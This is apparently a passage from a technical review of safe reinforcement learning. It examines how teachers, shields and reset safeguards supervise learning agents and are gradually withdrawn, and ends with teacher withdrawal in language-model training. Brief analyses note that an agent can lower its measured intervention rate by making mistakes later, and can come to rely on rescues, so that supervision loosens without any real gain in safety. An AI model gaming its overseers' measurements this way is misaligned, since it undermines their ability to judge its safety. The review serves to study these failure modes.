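| 1% | 0.005 | 0.495 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 2,000 |

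The rule can tighten supervision much faster than it can loosen it, which is sensible. With a target of 0.1%, the threshold could rise by only about 0.06 over all of training. Costs fell to a low level with all four targets, and the 5% target gave the highest reward.

SRATRL changes the student's reward as well as controlling whether the teacher or the student chooses each action. Like SaGui, it adds to the reward the logarithm of the teacher's probability of choosing the student's action, multiplied by a safety weight. If the weight is 0.5, an action the teacher would choose 80% of the time reduces the reward by 0.11, and one it would choose 1% of the time reduces it by 2.3. The weight falls as the student meets its safety limit.

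The method stores the teacher's and student's driving in separate replay buffers (collections of past experience used for training). The share of each training batch that comes from the teacher's buffer depends on the intervention rate, so the student trains on fewer teacher examples as the teacher takes over less often. The algorithm also gives less weight to teacher actions that the student would be unlikely to choose.

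SRATRL estimates the value of the next state as if the student will keep driving, so the student should get no credit for rewards the teacher would earn after a takeover. This reduces the student's incentive to get the teacher to take over. Xue and colleagues' value estimates include the teacher's later driving, so their penalty for interventions matters more.

### How the teacher can withdraw without any gain in safety

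SRATRL's update rule can remove supervision even if the student's driving never changes. The rule raises the threshold when the intervention rate is low, on the assumption that a low rate means a safer student. But a higher threshold also lowers the rate, because fewer costs exceed it, and the lower rate then raises the threshold again. SRATRL's developers do not discuss this weakness, but it follows from the equation.

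To see this, let *r*(τ) be the intervention rate for a student that has stopped learning, and let τ₀ be the threshold at which that rate equals the target. Close to τ₀, the update gives

$$\tau_{\text{new}}-\tau_0\approx\big(1+\kappa\,|r'(\tau_0)|\big)\,(\tau-\tau_0),$$

where $r'(\tau_0)$ is the slope of *r*, which is negative. The multiplier is greater than 1, so any distance from τ₀ grows. A threshold that starts slightly too high keeps rising, and one that starts slightly too low keeps falling.

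Suppose the intervention rate is 0.4 × (1 − τ) and the target is 10%, so τ₀ is 0.75. Two students drive identically and never improve, but one starts with a threshold of 0.80 and the other with 0.70. For simplicity, the rule uses only the latest epoch's rate.

| Epochs | Student A: threshold | Student A: intervention rate | Student B: threshold | Student B: intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
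| 0 | 0.80 | 8.0% | 0.70 | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 6.5% | 0.66 | 13.5% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 4.0% | 0.60 | 16.0% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0.49 | 20.3% |

After nine epochs, student A drives without a teacher, while student B is under much stricter supervision. Averaging the rate over several epochs slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. Reversing the sign of the update would hold the rate near its target, but supervision would then get stricter as the student improved.

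The takeover rule distorts the intervention rate further. In a 100-step episode, a close approach at step 10 puts the teacher in control for the remaining 90 steps, while the same mistake at step 90 does so for only 10. A student can therefore lower its rate by making the same mistake later.

The safety weight partly protects against this failure. It responds to cost rather than to the intervention rate, so if a higher threshold leads to riskier driving, the weight should pull the student more strongly towards the teacher's behaviour. That may teach the student to drive more safely, but it doesn't directly lower the threshold.

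SRATRL's published intervention curve doesn't show whether this happened. The intervention rate fell quickly early in training and stayed well below that of Peng and colleagues' method, but either a safer student or a rising threshold would produce such a curve. The researchers did not plot the threshold or report its starting value or maximum.

The worst case is unlikely in this experiment, because the final student was much safer in testing than the untrained one. But the test results don't show how much of the fall in interventions came from better driving. The researchers could measure this by counting how often the student's cost exceeded the starting threshold. The training records already contain the cost at every step, and as long as the current threshold is no lower than the starting threshold, the student is still driving when its cost first exceeds the starting threshold.

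### What SRATRL's tests found

After 500,000 training steps, the researchers tested each method with several random seeds and 100 episodes per seed. The table gives results for medium traffic and the crash rate in recorded traffic from US Highway 101. SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag are standard algorithms with an adjustable penalty for unsafe behavior. Fine-tuning continues training the teacher's policy on the new task.

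| Method | Reward | Safety cost | Crashes | Crashes in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% | 9% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 44.55 | 0.60 | 3% | 11% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.62 | 0.84 | 3% | 10% |
| PPO-Lag | 42.54 | 0.68 | 5% | 15% |
| SAC-Lag | 43.57 | 1.69 | 8% | 39% |

SRATRL had the highest reward and lowest cost in both settings, but in recorded traffic its crash rate was only one percentage point lower than fine-tuning's. Recorded cars follow their original paths and can't brake for the student, which may explain some of the extra crashes.

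The researchers do not say that they switched the teacher off for these tests. However, they separately compared the teacher's policy with the student's before and after training, and the trained student's scores were identical to SRATRL's in medium traffic, so the student probably drove alone.

| Policy | Reward | Safety cost | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% |
| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% |
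| Trained student | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% |

If so, the trained student crashed as rarely as its teacher and was much better at the task. A mediocre teacher was enough, which agrees with Xue and colleagues' results.

The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time. In medium traffic, replacing the moving threshold with a fixed intervention setting raised the crash rate from 1% to 6% and the cost from 0.11 to 0.28. This is evidence for adapting the teacher's role, but the researchers tested only one fixed setting and do not describe it. A better-chosen one might have matched the moving threshold. Removing the weighting of the teacher's examples raised the crash rate to 5%, and removing the change to the reward raised it to 2%. With all three parts removed, the student crashed in 39% of episodes.

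SRATRL has no formal safety guarantee. The researchers prove only that the return of the teacher–student mixture stays within a certain distance of the teacher's return. With γ = 0.99 and a probability of at least 1% for every action, that bound is informative only if the teacher accounts for about 99.7% of the weighted disagreement, at which point the student hardly drives.

### When supervision can come back

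Some feedback rules reduce supervision but never restore it. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting plugs and opening drawers. Their system, AutoSERL, guides the arm back when it strays more than 2 centimetres from a recorded demonstration and frees it when it gets stuck. After the first successful episode with fewer than 10 interventions, the system switches off all help for good.

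Removing the help was useful on the drawer task, where a policy that kept it throughout training peaked at about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to over-reliance on corrections. Raising the limit from 10 interventions to 50 also hurt performance, because the help ended too early. With the standard limit, the final policies succeeded without help in all 50 test episodes on each of six tasks, though these tests did not measure safety violations.

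A single good episode may be luck, however. If an unready policy has a 2% chance of passing in any episode, it has an 87% chance of passing at least once in 100 episodes, and the rule cannot restore the help afterward. Liu and colleagues used the rule only when every episode started from the same position. When they varied the starting position, they kept the help on throughout training.

SRATRL's rule can also withdraw the teacher permanently, even though it can lower the threshold as well as raise it. If the maximum threshold is 1, no cost can exceed the threshold once it reaches that maximum. The intervention rate then stays at zero however badly the student drives, so the rule never lowers the threshold again. With a maximum below 1, the teacher could still intervene.

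To bring the teacher back reliably, a rule needs a signal that loosening the supervision doesn't silence. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use the student's predicted danger and the unfamiliarity of its surroundings. A learned model predicts what will happen next, and an expert takes over when a danger score, which combines predicted safety cost with the model's uncertainty, exceeds a threshold:

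$$\tau=\tau_{\max}-\rho\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}).$$

Here ρ runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the model's recent predictions have been wrong. If the threshold ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, a danger score of 0.5 leaves the student in control on a familiar road but brings in the expert on a very unfamiliar one.

The researchers tested this by moving a simulated car to a new route after 1,000 episodes. Takeovers increased immediately and then declined as the student adapted. Its success rate fell less and recovered faster than that of students trained without an expert. The expert did not take part in the autonomous evaluation, but it had already trained on the new route. A car in an unfamiliar situation may have no expert trained for it.

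This threshold doesn't depend on the intervention rate, so it avoids SRATRL's feedback loop. But the model's predictions can improve without the student driving any better. A dangerous junction may become familiar to the model, which raises the threshold. Safety then depends on the model predicting the danger correctly. Hu and colleagues warn that faulty sensors or very unusual situations can make the danger score unreliable.

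A more direct approach is to check regularly what the student can do without help. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a robot arm that has two automated helpers. One steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and the other carries out a programmed plan. A learned scheduler chooses between the student and the helpers. Because the scheduler may keep choosing a reliable helper without detecting that the student has improved, the method periodically forces it to choose the student for a set number of steps.

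The student passes this check if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far, or if it completes the task. Several passes in a row lengthen the next unassisted period. Straying too far or causing a safety failure shortens it. The student has no automated help during the check, so loosening the supervision can't produce a pass by itself.

Across five real-world tasks, the method succeeded in 89.67% of trials, compared with 83.67% for the best alternatives. People intervened 0.77% of the time, compared with 14.29% for AutoSERL. The 0.77% figure leaves out the automated helpers, so it measures how much human work the method saves rather than how independent the student is. The checks carry some risk because the arm has to act without its helpers before anyone knows whether it can. Lin and colleagues keep a person ready to take over.

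## Learning the order of safeguards from earlier students

A feedback rule determines when to reduce supervision, but somebody has to choose its thresholds. Training a single student gives little evidence about whether those thresholds were right, because once training ends it is too late to train that student differently. Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning (CISR) instead trains many students in turn. Turchetta and colleagues measure how well each student performs without supervision and use the results to improve the rule for the next.

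They compare the method to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Parents first fit training wheels, then run alongside ready to catch the child, then rely on knee and elbow guards, and finally let the child ride unprotected. Any of these safeguards would keep the child safe while it was in use, but training wheels eventually hold the child back. The parents move on when the child rides well enough with the current safeguard, and they know roughly when to do so because earlier generations learned the same way.

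In CISR the safeguards are reset controllers, and the teacher is an algorithm that decides which one to use at each stage.

### What a safeguard changes for the student

Each safeguard has its own set of trigger states, $\mathcal{D}_i$, and its own reset distribution over safe states. The student therefore solves an altered CMDP, which has the same states and actions as the original but different consequences in the trigger states.

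The step in which a rescue happens earns a reward of zero, so a rescue costs the student nothing directly. To discourage reliance on rescues, Turchetta and colleagues add a second limit to the problem:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\sum_t r_i\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{1}(s_t\in\mathcal{D})\Big]\le\kappa_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{1}(s_t\in\mathcal{D}_i)\Big]\le\tau_i .$$

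$\mathbb{E}_i$ is an average over episodes with safeguard *i* switched on, and $r_i$ is the reward in those episodes. The first limit, $\kappa_i$, covers violations despite the safeguard. The second, $\tau_i$, limits rescues. With $\tau_i$ = 0.1, the student may enter trigger states once every ten episodes on average. The learning algorithm enforces both limits with Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable penalties that Peng and colleagues used for their driving guardian.

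A soft reset puts the student back one step, and a hard reset sends it back to the start.

### Why the student cannot fail during training

Turchetta and colleagues prove two propositions, one about safety during training and one about safety afterwards. The first requires that the trigger set include every unsafe state and that no action taken outside the set lead directly to an unsafe state.

For example, suppose a student crosses a frozen lake one square at a time and must not fall into a hole. If every square next to a hole is a trigger state, the student cannot reach the hole without being rescued first. If a gust of wind could push the student two squares at once, a ring of trigger states one square wide would no longer be enough. The condition has to cover every possible move, however unlikely.

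The guarantee depends only on the safeguard, so it holds however badly the student behaves. It also holds whenever the teacher switches safeguards, as long as every safeguard in the teacher's library meets the condition. The teacher can therefore try different orders without endangering the student.

### When the student will be safe alone

The second proposition covers the student after training. If the original task allows a failure rate of κ, and

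$$\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa,$$

then any policy that meets the limits with safeguard *i* on also meets the original limit with the safeguard off.

This follows from comparing two runs of the same frozen policy, one with the safeguard and one without. The runs are identical until the student first enters a trigger state, so the chance of entering one is the same in both. That chance is at most $\tau_i$, because the average number of rescues per episode is at least the share of episodes with a rescue. In the worst case, every episode that enters a trigger state fails without the safeguard. Failures that bypass the trigger states add at most $\kappa_i$.

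Suppose the designer accepts failure in at most 5% of episodes, so $\kappa = 0.05$, and the safeguard prevents every violation, so $\kappa_i = 0$. A soft reset with a tolerance of 0.1 cannot certify this limit, because up to 10% of episodes might include a rescue, and each of those might have failed without the safeguard. A hard reset with a tolerance of 0 can certify it, but so can a soft reset with a tolerance of 0.05, because the difference comes from the tolerance and not from where the reset puts the student.

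The bound is often pessimistic. On a slippery surface, a student walking past a hole might have a 10% chance of sliding into it. A policy that enters a square next to a hole once every ten episodes and then moves away would fail in about 1% of episodes, but the proposition guarantees only that it fails in at most 10%. Repeated rescues also inflate the count. A student that a soft reset rescues five times in a row in 2% of its episodes reaches the tolerance of 0.1, although on its own it could fail in at most 2% of episodes.

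A designer can use the same argument to test a finished student safely, by freezing the policy, leaving the safeguard on and counting rescues. If the student must pass through a trigger state to reach an unsafe one, the share of episodes with a rescue is an upper limit on the failure rate without the safeguard. With no rescues in 300 episodes, that failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the student will face the same conditions later. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a rescue.

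### How the teacher learns when to switch

The teacher works through a list of safeguards in order. Before each possible switch, it measures the student's return and how far the student's rescue rate exceeds the tolerance. It moves to the next safeguard if the return is high enough and the excess is low enough. Suppose a soft reset has a tolerance of 0.1 rescues per episode, and leaving it requires a return of at least 4 and an excess of at most 0.05. A student with a return of 4.3 and 0.12 rescues per episode moves on, because its excess is 0.02, but would stay if it had 0.30 rescues per episode.

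A rule with *K* switches needs *K* + 1 safeguards and two thresholds for each switch, which makes 3*K* + 1 parameters. Turchetta and colleagues tune them by Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. A statistical model predicts a student's final score for any setting *x* and estimates its own uncertainty. The next student trains with the setting that maximizes

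$$\mu(x)+b\,\sigma(x),$$

where μ is the predicted score, σ the uncertainty and *b* the weight on uncertainty. With *b* = 2, a setting with a predicted score of 4.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3 comes before one with 5.2 and 0.05, because 5.5 is more than 5.3. The method therefore spends some students on settings that might turn out to be better than they look.

The experiments scored each student by its return in the original task with no safeguard. This protects CISR from a weakness of SRATRL, whose threshold can rise because a lenient supervisor rarely intervenes. A lenient safeguard can also cause a CISR rule to move a student on too early, but that student will then score poorly without a safeguard, and the optimization will make that rule less likely to be used for later students. Because the score did not count failures, tuning did not directly favour the safer of two students with equal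 returns.

### Crossing the frozen lake

The first experiment used a 10 × 10 version of Frozen Lake, a standard test in which the student must reach a goal without falling into the water. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 6, and any other step gives −0.01. The student sees the whole map except the trigger squares.

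The teacher had three safeguards. Two were soft resets, which triggered one and two squares from danger and had a tolerance of 0.1. The third was a hard reset, which triggered one square from danger and had a tolerance of 0. Each student trained for 110,000 steps, with at most two switches between safeguards. The teacher tuned seven parameters over 30 students, using random settings for the first ten.

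Turchetta and colleagues then trained ten new students with each method and tested them without safeguards. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds. "Bandit", a rule from earlier research, tries the safeguards on each student separately and learns nothing from earlier students.

| Training | Success alone | Return alone | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 76.8% | 4.33 | 3,076 |
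| Soft reset, one square | 85.0% | 4.84 | 0 |
| Soft reset, two squares | 82.7% | 4.67 | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0.0% | −0.22 | 0 |
| Bandit | 57.4% | 3.08 | 0 |
| Learned sequence | 96.0% | 5.37 | 0 |

The learned sequence began with a soft reset and later switched to a hard one. Under the soft reset, students soon found the goal because a mistake set them back by only one square. Their performance then levelled off, since they had learned in an environment where mistakes had little consequence. Students that had only the hard reset kept returning to the start and never reached the goal. Switching from soft to hard let students find the goal first and then practise under conditions closer to those they would face alone, where a mistake ends the attempt.

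Each step lowers the return by 0.01, so the returns imply that students trained with the learned sequence took about 39 steps per episode and those trained with the one-square soft reset took about 26. The difference is consistent with longer routes that keep further from the water.

The students trained only with the hard reset seem to have been unsafe. They never reached the goal, yet their return implies that their episodes lasted only about 22 steps. Many of these episodes must have ended in the water, because a time limit alone cannot explain why they were shorter on average than other students' episodes. A policy that met the hard reset's tolerance of 0 would never have gone near the water. This does not contradict the proposition, which applies only to students that meet the limits, and these students apparently did not.

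### Landing on the Moon

In Lunar Lander, the student has to land a spacecraft on ground whose shape changes every episode. Only the landing pad in the middle is always flat. The student knows its position but not its height above the ground, so the pad is the only place where it can be sure of landing safely.

Both safeguards rescued the craft if it came down over the pad too fast or too tilted. Elsewhere, they rescued any craft that dropped below a funnel-shaped boundary around the pad. The narrow funnel was so steep that a craft a quarter of the pad's width outside the pad was rescued below a height of 2, on a map 2 units wide. With the wide funnel, a craft at the same spot could descend to 0.05.

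The teacher could switch once, so it had four parameters. Because results varied a lot between students, Turchetta and colleagues trained ten students for each setting they tried, each for 1.5 million steps. In the table, "alone" means without a safeguard after training, and the last column is the total number of crashes and flights off the edge of the map, averaged over three repetitions of the experiment.

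| Training | Failures during training | Failures alone | Failures alone, three repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 30.0% | 23.8% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% | 9.9% |

The learned sequence reduced failures during training by a factor of almost 770. The few that remained show that the funnels did not fully surround the unsafe states, so the training guarantee did not strictly apply. The students failed slightly more often on their own than students that had trained without protection (10.5% against 7.9%), though the gap was smaller in the repetitions. The figure of 30.0% for the narrow funnel is probably too high, since it and the same students' 72.4% success rate add up to more than 100%.

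The order matters for much the same reason as on the lake. The narrow funnel guides the craft down to the pad, so students soon land successfully but never visit most of the sky. The wide funnel lets them go almost anywhere, which makes learning slower and the task more realistic. Students that switched from the narrow funnel to the wide one failed about half as often as those trained with only the better of the two.

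The students still depended heavily on the safeguards. A training episode lasted at most 500 steps, so each student had at least 3,000 episodes and failed in no more than about 0.05% of them. After training, without the safeguards, it failed in 10.5%. The safeguards had prevented nearly every failure during training, so most of the later failures must have passed through states where a safeguard would have rescued the student. By the end of training, students must still have been entering those states in roughly a tenth of their episodes or more.

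### Using the same sequence for different students

Turchetta and colleagues reused the lunar sequence, without retuning it, for two other kinds of student. The first kind had noisy position readings, with a typical error of 2.5% of the pad's width, but the safeguard still had the true position. These students trained for a third longer, with a higher maximum penalty for breaking the limits. The second kind had a smaller neural network, with one hidden layer instead of two.

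| Training | Noisy students: failures alone | Smaller students: failures alone |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 11.6% | 4.6% |
| Narrow funnel | 33.5% | 16.3% |
| Wide funnel | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Narrow, then wide | 13.5% | 5.1% |

These figures are also averages over three repetitions. Training remained about as safe as before. Each student failed two or three times under the learned sequence, compared with more than 1,000 times without a safeguard. For smaller students, the sequence kept its full advantage over either funnel alone. For noisy students, its failure rate was only one percentage point below that of the wide funnel, well within the variation between repetitions, although these students landed successfully somewhat more often with the sequence (83.4% against 78.8%).

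The students that transferred well were quite similar to the original students and flew the same craft with the same safeguards. Turchetta and colleagues suggest tuning a sequence in simulation and then using it to train physical robots, but did not test this.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bicycle comparison ends with a child riding alone, but CISR's training ends one stage earlier, while the student still has a safeguard. CISR withdraws protection gradually by replacing one safeguard with another that makes training more like the real task, but the last safeguard disappears all at once. Carr and colleagues' agents, by contrast, kept learning while their shield faded and could correct mistakes that only showed up without it.

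Whether the sudden removal is safe depends on the student's learning algorithm. The theory assumes a solver that, with enough practice, always finds a policy within the limits if one exists. No deep reinforcement learning algorithm guarantees this, and the students on the lake with only a hard reset show what can happen without such a guarantee. A designer therefore has to judge safety by the finished student's rescue rate rather than rely on having set the tolerance to 0.

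The other demanding assumption is that a safeguard can always save the student. All four reviewers for the NeurIPS conference supported accepting Turchetta and colleagues' paper, though with reservations, and one considered this assumption strong. That reviewer asked how a designer could surround the unsafe states with trigger states without knowing how the environment works. Turchetta and colleagues concede in the published paper that designing a safeguard may take approximate, local knowledge. They give aircraft stall prevention as one example of a system that comes close to what the theory requires.

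The same reviewer pointed out that the eventual-safety proposition, as first submitted, could fail if a student reached an unsafe state without passing through a trigger state. The published version allows for this with the separate limit $\kappa_i$.

### What the earlier students cost

A reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues observed that a tuned sequence looks efficient only if one ignores the students used to tune it. In the lake environment, tuning took 30 students and 3.3 million steps, and the resulting sequence trains one student in 110,000 steps. In Lunar Lander, the teacher tried 14 settings with ten students each, using 140 students and 210 million steps in total.

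If the 140 students failed as often during training as students did under the two fixed funnels, between 1.0 and 3.4 times each, they had between 140 and 480 failures in total, compared with more than 1,200 for a single student without a safeguard.

However, this count leaves out the final tests. CISR's design includes a safeguard for testing students, but in the experiments Turchetta and colleagues scored each student in the original task with no protection. Suppose each of the 140 students made 100 test landings and failed in 10% of them. That would add 1,400 failures, more than occur when training one student without any safeguard. On a physical robot, the designer would have to test with a safeguard on, which would make the score a less direct measure of the student's own performance.

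Another reviewer noted that the first students have a worse experience than later ones and asked whether this would raise ethical questions in real settings. It hardly matters for simulated students, but the first few real vehicles might share the road with people while the teacher is still trying out poor sequences.

It is also unclear how much the optimization achieved. Two funnels and one switch allow only four orders, and the teacher tried all four before the optimization began. A designer might have guessed "narrow, then wide" and switched halfway through training. One reviewer asked for a comparison with switching at regular intervals, and the published experiments do not include one. They include the bandit rule, which did worse on the lake than either soft reset alone, but that rule must use part of each student's training to explore the options. The results are stronger evidence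 that the order of safeguards matters than that it needs to be learned from 30 or 140 students.

Sootla and colleagues compared CISR only in principle with Simmer, their method of gradually raising a safety budget. Simmer needs no earlier students because it adjusts its schedule while a single agent learns. They consider Simmer better for a new task about which little is known, and CISR better when a sequence can carry over from a similar task. They add that CISR solves a narrower problem than most safe reinforcement learning because any unsafe state ends the episode, so it cannot represent a small harm that would be acceptable a few times but not often. Simmer lets training continue after a violation, and they say that adding resets like CISR's could improve it.

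### Changing the task instead of the safeguard

Most later work on safe curricula has dropped CISR's two main features, the resets and the series of students. Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, criticize the need to train several additional agents and, like Sootla and colleagues, want a definition of safety that tolerates small costs. Their agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves through a fixed series of harder ones that gradually add hazards to its path. Nothing intervenes when the agent is in danger, but the early versions contain few hazards.

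They measure safety by regret, the total cost above the limit over all of training. With a limit of 5, three episodes with expected costs of 3, 9 and 6 give a regret of 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. Being well below the limit in one episode does not make up for exceeding it in another.

Toonen and Simão tried moving agents to the next stage at fixed times, and also moving each agent once it had completed the task at a low expected cost for enough epochs (blocks of 1,000 steps). With PPO-Lag, the second method had the lowest regret on the three hardest tasks, mainly because it avoided the burst of costs that otherwise occurs early in training. Its return was slightly lower than without a curriculum. With two other algorithms, many agents never met the standard for moving on and so never reached the target task. A strict rule for reducing protection can therefore keep an agent in the easy stages indefinitely,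 where it looks safe but learns little about the real task.

*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) generates the series of tasks automatically. Its method, SCG, chooses where to place the agent's goal and how close the agent must get to it. SCG first looks for goals the agent can reach at low cost, then for goals with high rewards, and finally moves towards the goals the designer cares about, as long as predicted cost stays low and reward stays high.

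The first phase matters because the easiest route to a difficult task may be dangerous. In one test, a maze, a hazardous area lies between the start and the target goals. A standard curriculum method moved the goal toward the target in small steps and placed it among the hazards, so the agent had to either enter them or fail the task. SCG instead moved the goals along a safe corridor at the side.

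Across three simulated tasks, SCG produced agents with zero cost and the highest success rates in the typical run, and it had the lowest regret of the methods that achieved both. When Koprulu and colleagues removed the safety-first phase in one task, several runs ended with unsafe agents. Regret was highest without either of the first two phases. SCG offers no guarantee about violations during training, and it may take several rounds to find safe tasks if the initial ones are dangerous.

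These methods give up CISR's protection during training so that the agent can spend time in the real task. Their final stage is the target task without a safeguard, where the agent can still learn from its mistakes. A task curriculum is suitable when a few falls are acceptable and the designer can create easier versions of the task, but CISR is a better choice for a robot that must never fall.

### Changing the rule or the limit

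A designer can also keep the task the same and change what counts as unsafe. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) starts from an analogy with parents who expose their children to increasing risks. Each safeguard is a small program that tracks events and subtracts reward when the agent breaks the current rule. In a world modelled on Minecraft, the first rule forbids any contact with lava. A later rule allows contact once the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, because it could then build a bridge.

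These safeguards penalize the agent but never stop it, so the agent experiences the violation. Caution learned under one rule is meant to carry over to the next, so that the agent needs only a few mistakes to learn each new rule. Omi and colleagues report close to the minimum number of violations in the Minecraft-like world, a first-person shooter game and a language-model task. Their approach needs no reset controller or model of the environment, but the agent has to recognize hazards such as lava reliably enough for the program to track them.

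*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) starts with loose constraints and gradually tightens them until they match those the agent will face in use. Simmer starts with strict constraints and gradually loosens them. Tightening helps when strict constraints would make the task too hard to learn from scratch, as the hard reset did on the frozen lake. Starting strict helps when early violations are the main concern. CISR's sequence on the lake had both benefits, because the soft reset was lenient about mistakes and still prevented every failure.

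### Keeping the rescue and widening the limits

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a recent method closer to CISR, trains simulated walking robots with a recovery policy that takes over whenever a robot leaves a safe region around its normal standing pose. This region grows on a fixed schedule during training. Because the method only loosens a single safeguard, it needs no teacher to choose between safeguards and no earlier students to tune that teacher.

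They also correct an error in how such agents learn. Policy-gradient algorithms make actions more likely if they were part of a successful episode. When a recovery policy controls some of the steps, an ordinary algorithm treats those actions as the agent's own. SafeExplorer leaves them out:

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbb{1}[s_t\in\mathcal{M}]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,r(\tau)\Big].$$

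$\mathcal{M}$ is the region where the agent is in control, θ are the agent's adjustable parameters, and *r*(τ) is the return of the whole episode τ. The indicator removes every step that the recovery policy controlled.

Daneshmand and colleagues' SafeExplorer reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three simulated robots, compared with PPO without a recovery policy. Its final rewards were as high or higher. On one of the robots, a four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, but all ten SafeExplorer runs still reached the standard for success. None of the five alternative methods reached it in any run.

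The corrected formula maximizes the joint return of the agent and the recovery policy, because *r*(τ) includes any reward the robot collected after a rescue. The agent could therefore still learn to depend on being rescued. The researchers prove that the difference between this joint return and the agent's return alone shrinks as the safe region grows. But the difference depends on how often the agent would leave the region on its own, which nobody observes during training. They assume that the recovery policy stays on after training, so SafeExplorer makes learning safer but is not designed to withdraw the policy completely.

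How much a curriculum helps also depends on the task. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) compared direct training with a curriculum of increasingly difficult versions of several simulated tasks. The curriculum used the same total amount of training, split equally between the levels. It improved results for a walking robot and a humanoid, but not in a task where a robot moves to a goal. In a reaching task, it helped all but one algorithm.

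## Withdrawing a teacher's help when training language models

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning also have to decide when to withdraw a teacher's help. The teachers in their experiments help a model solve maths problems or shop online, but they don't block dangerous actions. The results are relevant to when to withdraw help and how models come to depend on it, but they don't show that safe behaviour survives withdrawal.

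A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an automatic checker then gives the answer a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, every score equals the average and the model gets no signal. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it succeeded in 0.26% of attempts before training. At that rate, about 98% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. A teacher can help the model get past this stage.

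### How the help enters training

One kind of teacher scores the student's own writing. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. The extra training signal for a token *y*, given the preceding text *h*, is

$$A=\log \pi_T(y\mid h)-\log \pi_S(y\mid h),$$

where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is +0.47. The teacher writes nothing itself, so the student already acts alone, and removing the teacher has no immediate effect on its behaviour. That may be why Tholl and colleagues' network-defence agents did about equally well whether a teacher that only changed the training loss left gradually or suddenly.

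Another kind of teacher gives a hint after a mistake, and the student tries again with the hint in front of it.

The student can also start from the opening of a worked solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews several such methods. R3 first gives the student most of the solution, leaving only a few tokens to write, and then moves the starting point back until the student writes everything. AdaBack adjusts how much of the solution it reveals for each problem, showing more after failures and less after successes. Hints and openings, like a shield, put the student in situations it might not have reached alone, so withdrawing them changes the task it faces.

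### When a teacher stops being useful

Huang and colleagues measured how the value of a teacher changes as the student improves. The student had 3 billion parameters. The teacher had 1.5 billion but had already trained on the task, following household instructions in a text simulation called ALFWorld. The researchers took the student at eight stages of training and trained each version for 15 more updates, with and without the teacher's scores. The table gives five of the eight results in percentage points.

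| Teacher's lead over the student | Change in success due to the teacher |
|---|---|
| +41.3 | +14.1 |
| +19.0 | +5.2 |
| +9.6 | +2.2 |
| −0.8 | −3.0 |
| −9.9 | −20.8 |

Their method, Gap-Adaptive Teacher Scheduling (GATS), therefore ties the weight on the teacher's signal to the remaining gap:

$$\lambda=\max\Big(1-\frac{M_S}{M_T},\,0\Big).$$

$M_T$ is the teacher's success rate at the end of its own training, and $M_S$ is the student's average success rate over its last five updates. If the teacher reached 60%, a student at 15% trains with a weight of 0.75 and a student at 45% with a weight of 0.25. When the student's average reaches 60%, the teacher's help ends permanently.

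This rule avoids the weakness of SRATRL, the driving method whose threshold could rise without any gain in safety. The student makes every attempt by itself, so reducing the teacher's weight cannot raise $M_S$ unless the student improves. Averaging over 640 attempts also makes a lucky pass less likely than under a rule that needs one good episode. But GATS cannot bring the teacher back if performance later falls, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work.

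Measuring how the student performs without the teacher is easy here because a failed shopping trip harms nobody. To apply the same rule to a shield, a designer would need to know the agent's violation rate without the shield. Measuring that rate directly would expose the agent to danger, and counting rescues, as with Turchetta and colleagues' safeguards, gives only an upper limit on it.

The researchers tested GATS on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Each student trained for 150 updates. The table gives average success rates over five sets of test tasks, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

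| Training | 1.5B teacher, 7B student | 1.5B teacher, 14B student | 3B teacher, 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own score | 40.9% | 40.9% | 50.8% |
| Student without a teacher | 53.0% | 61.9% | 53.0% |
| Teacher never withdrawn | 39.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% |
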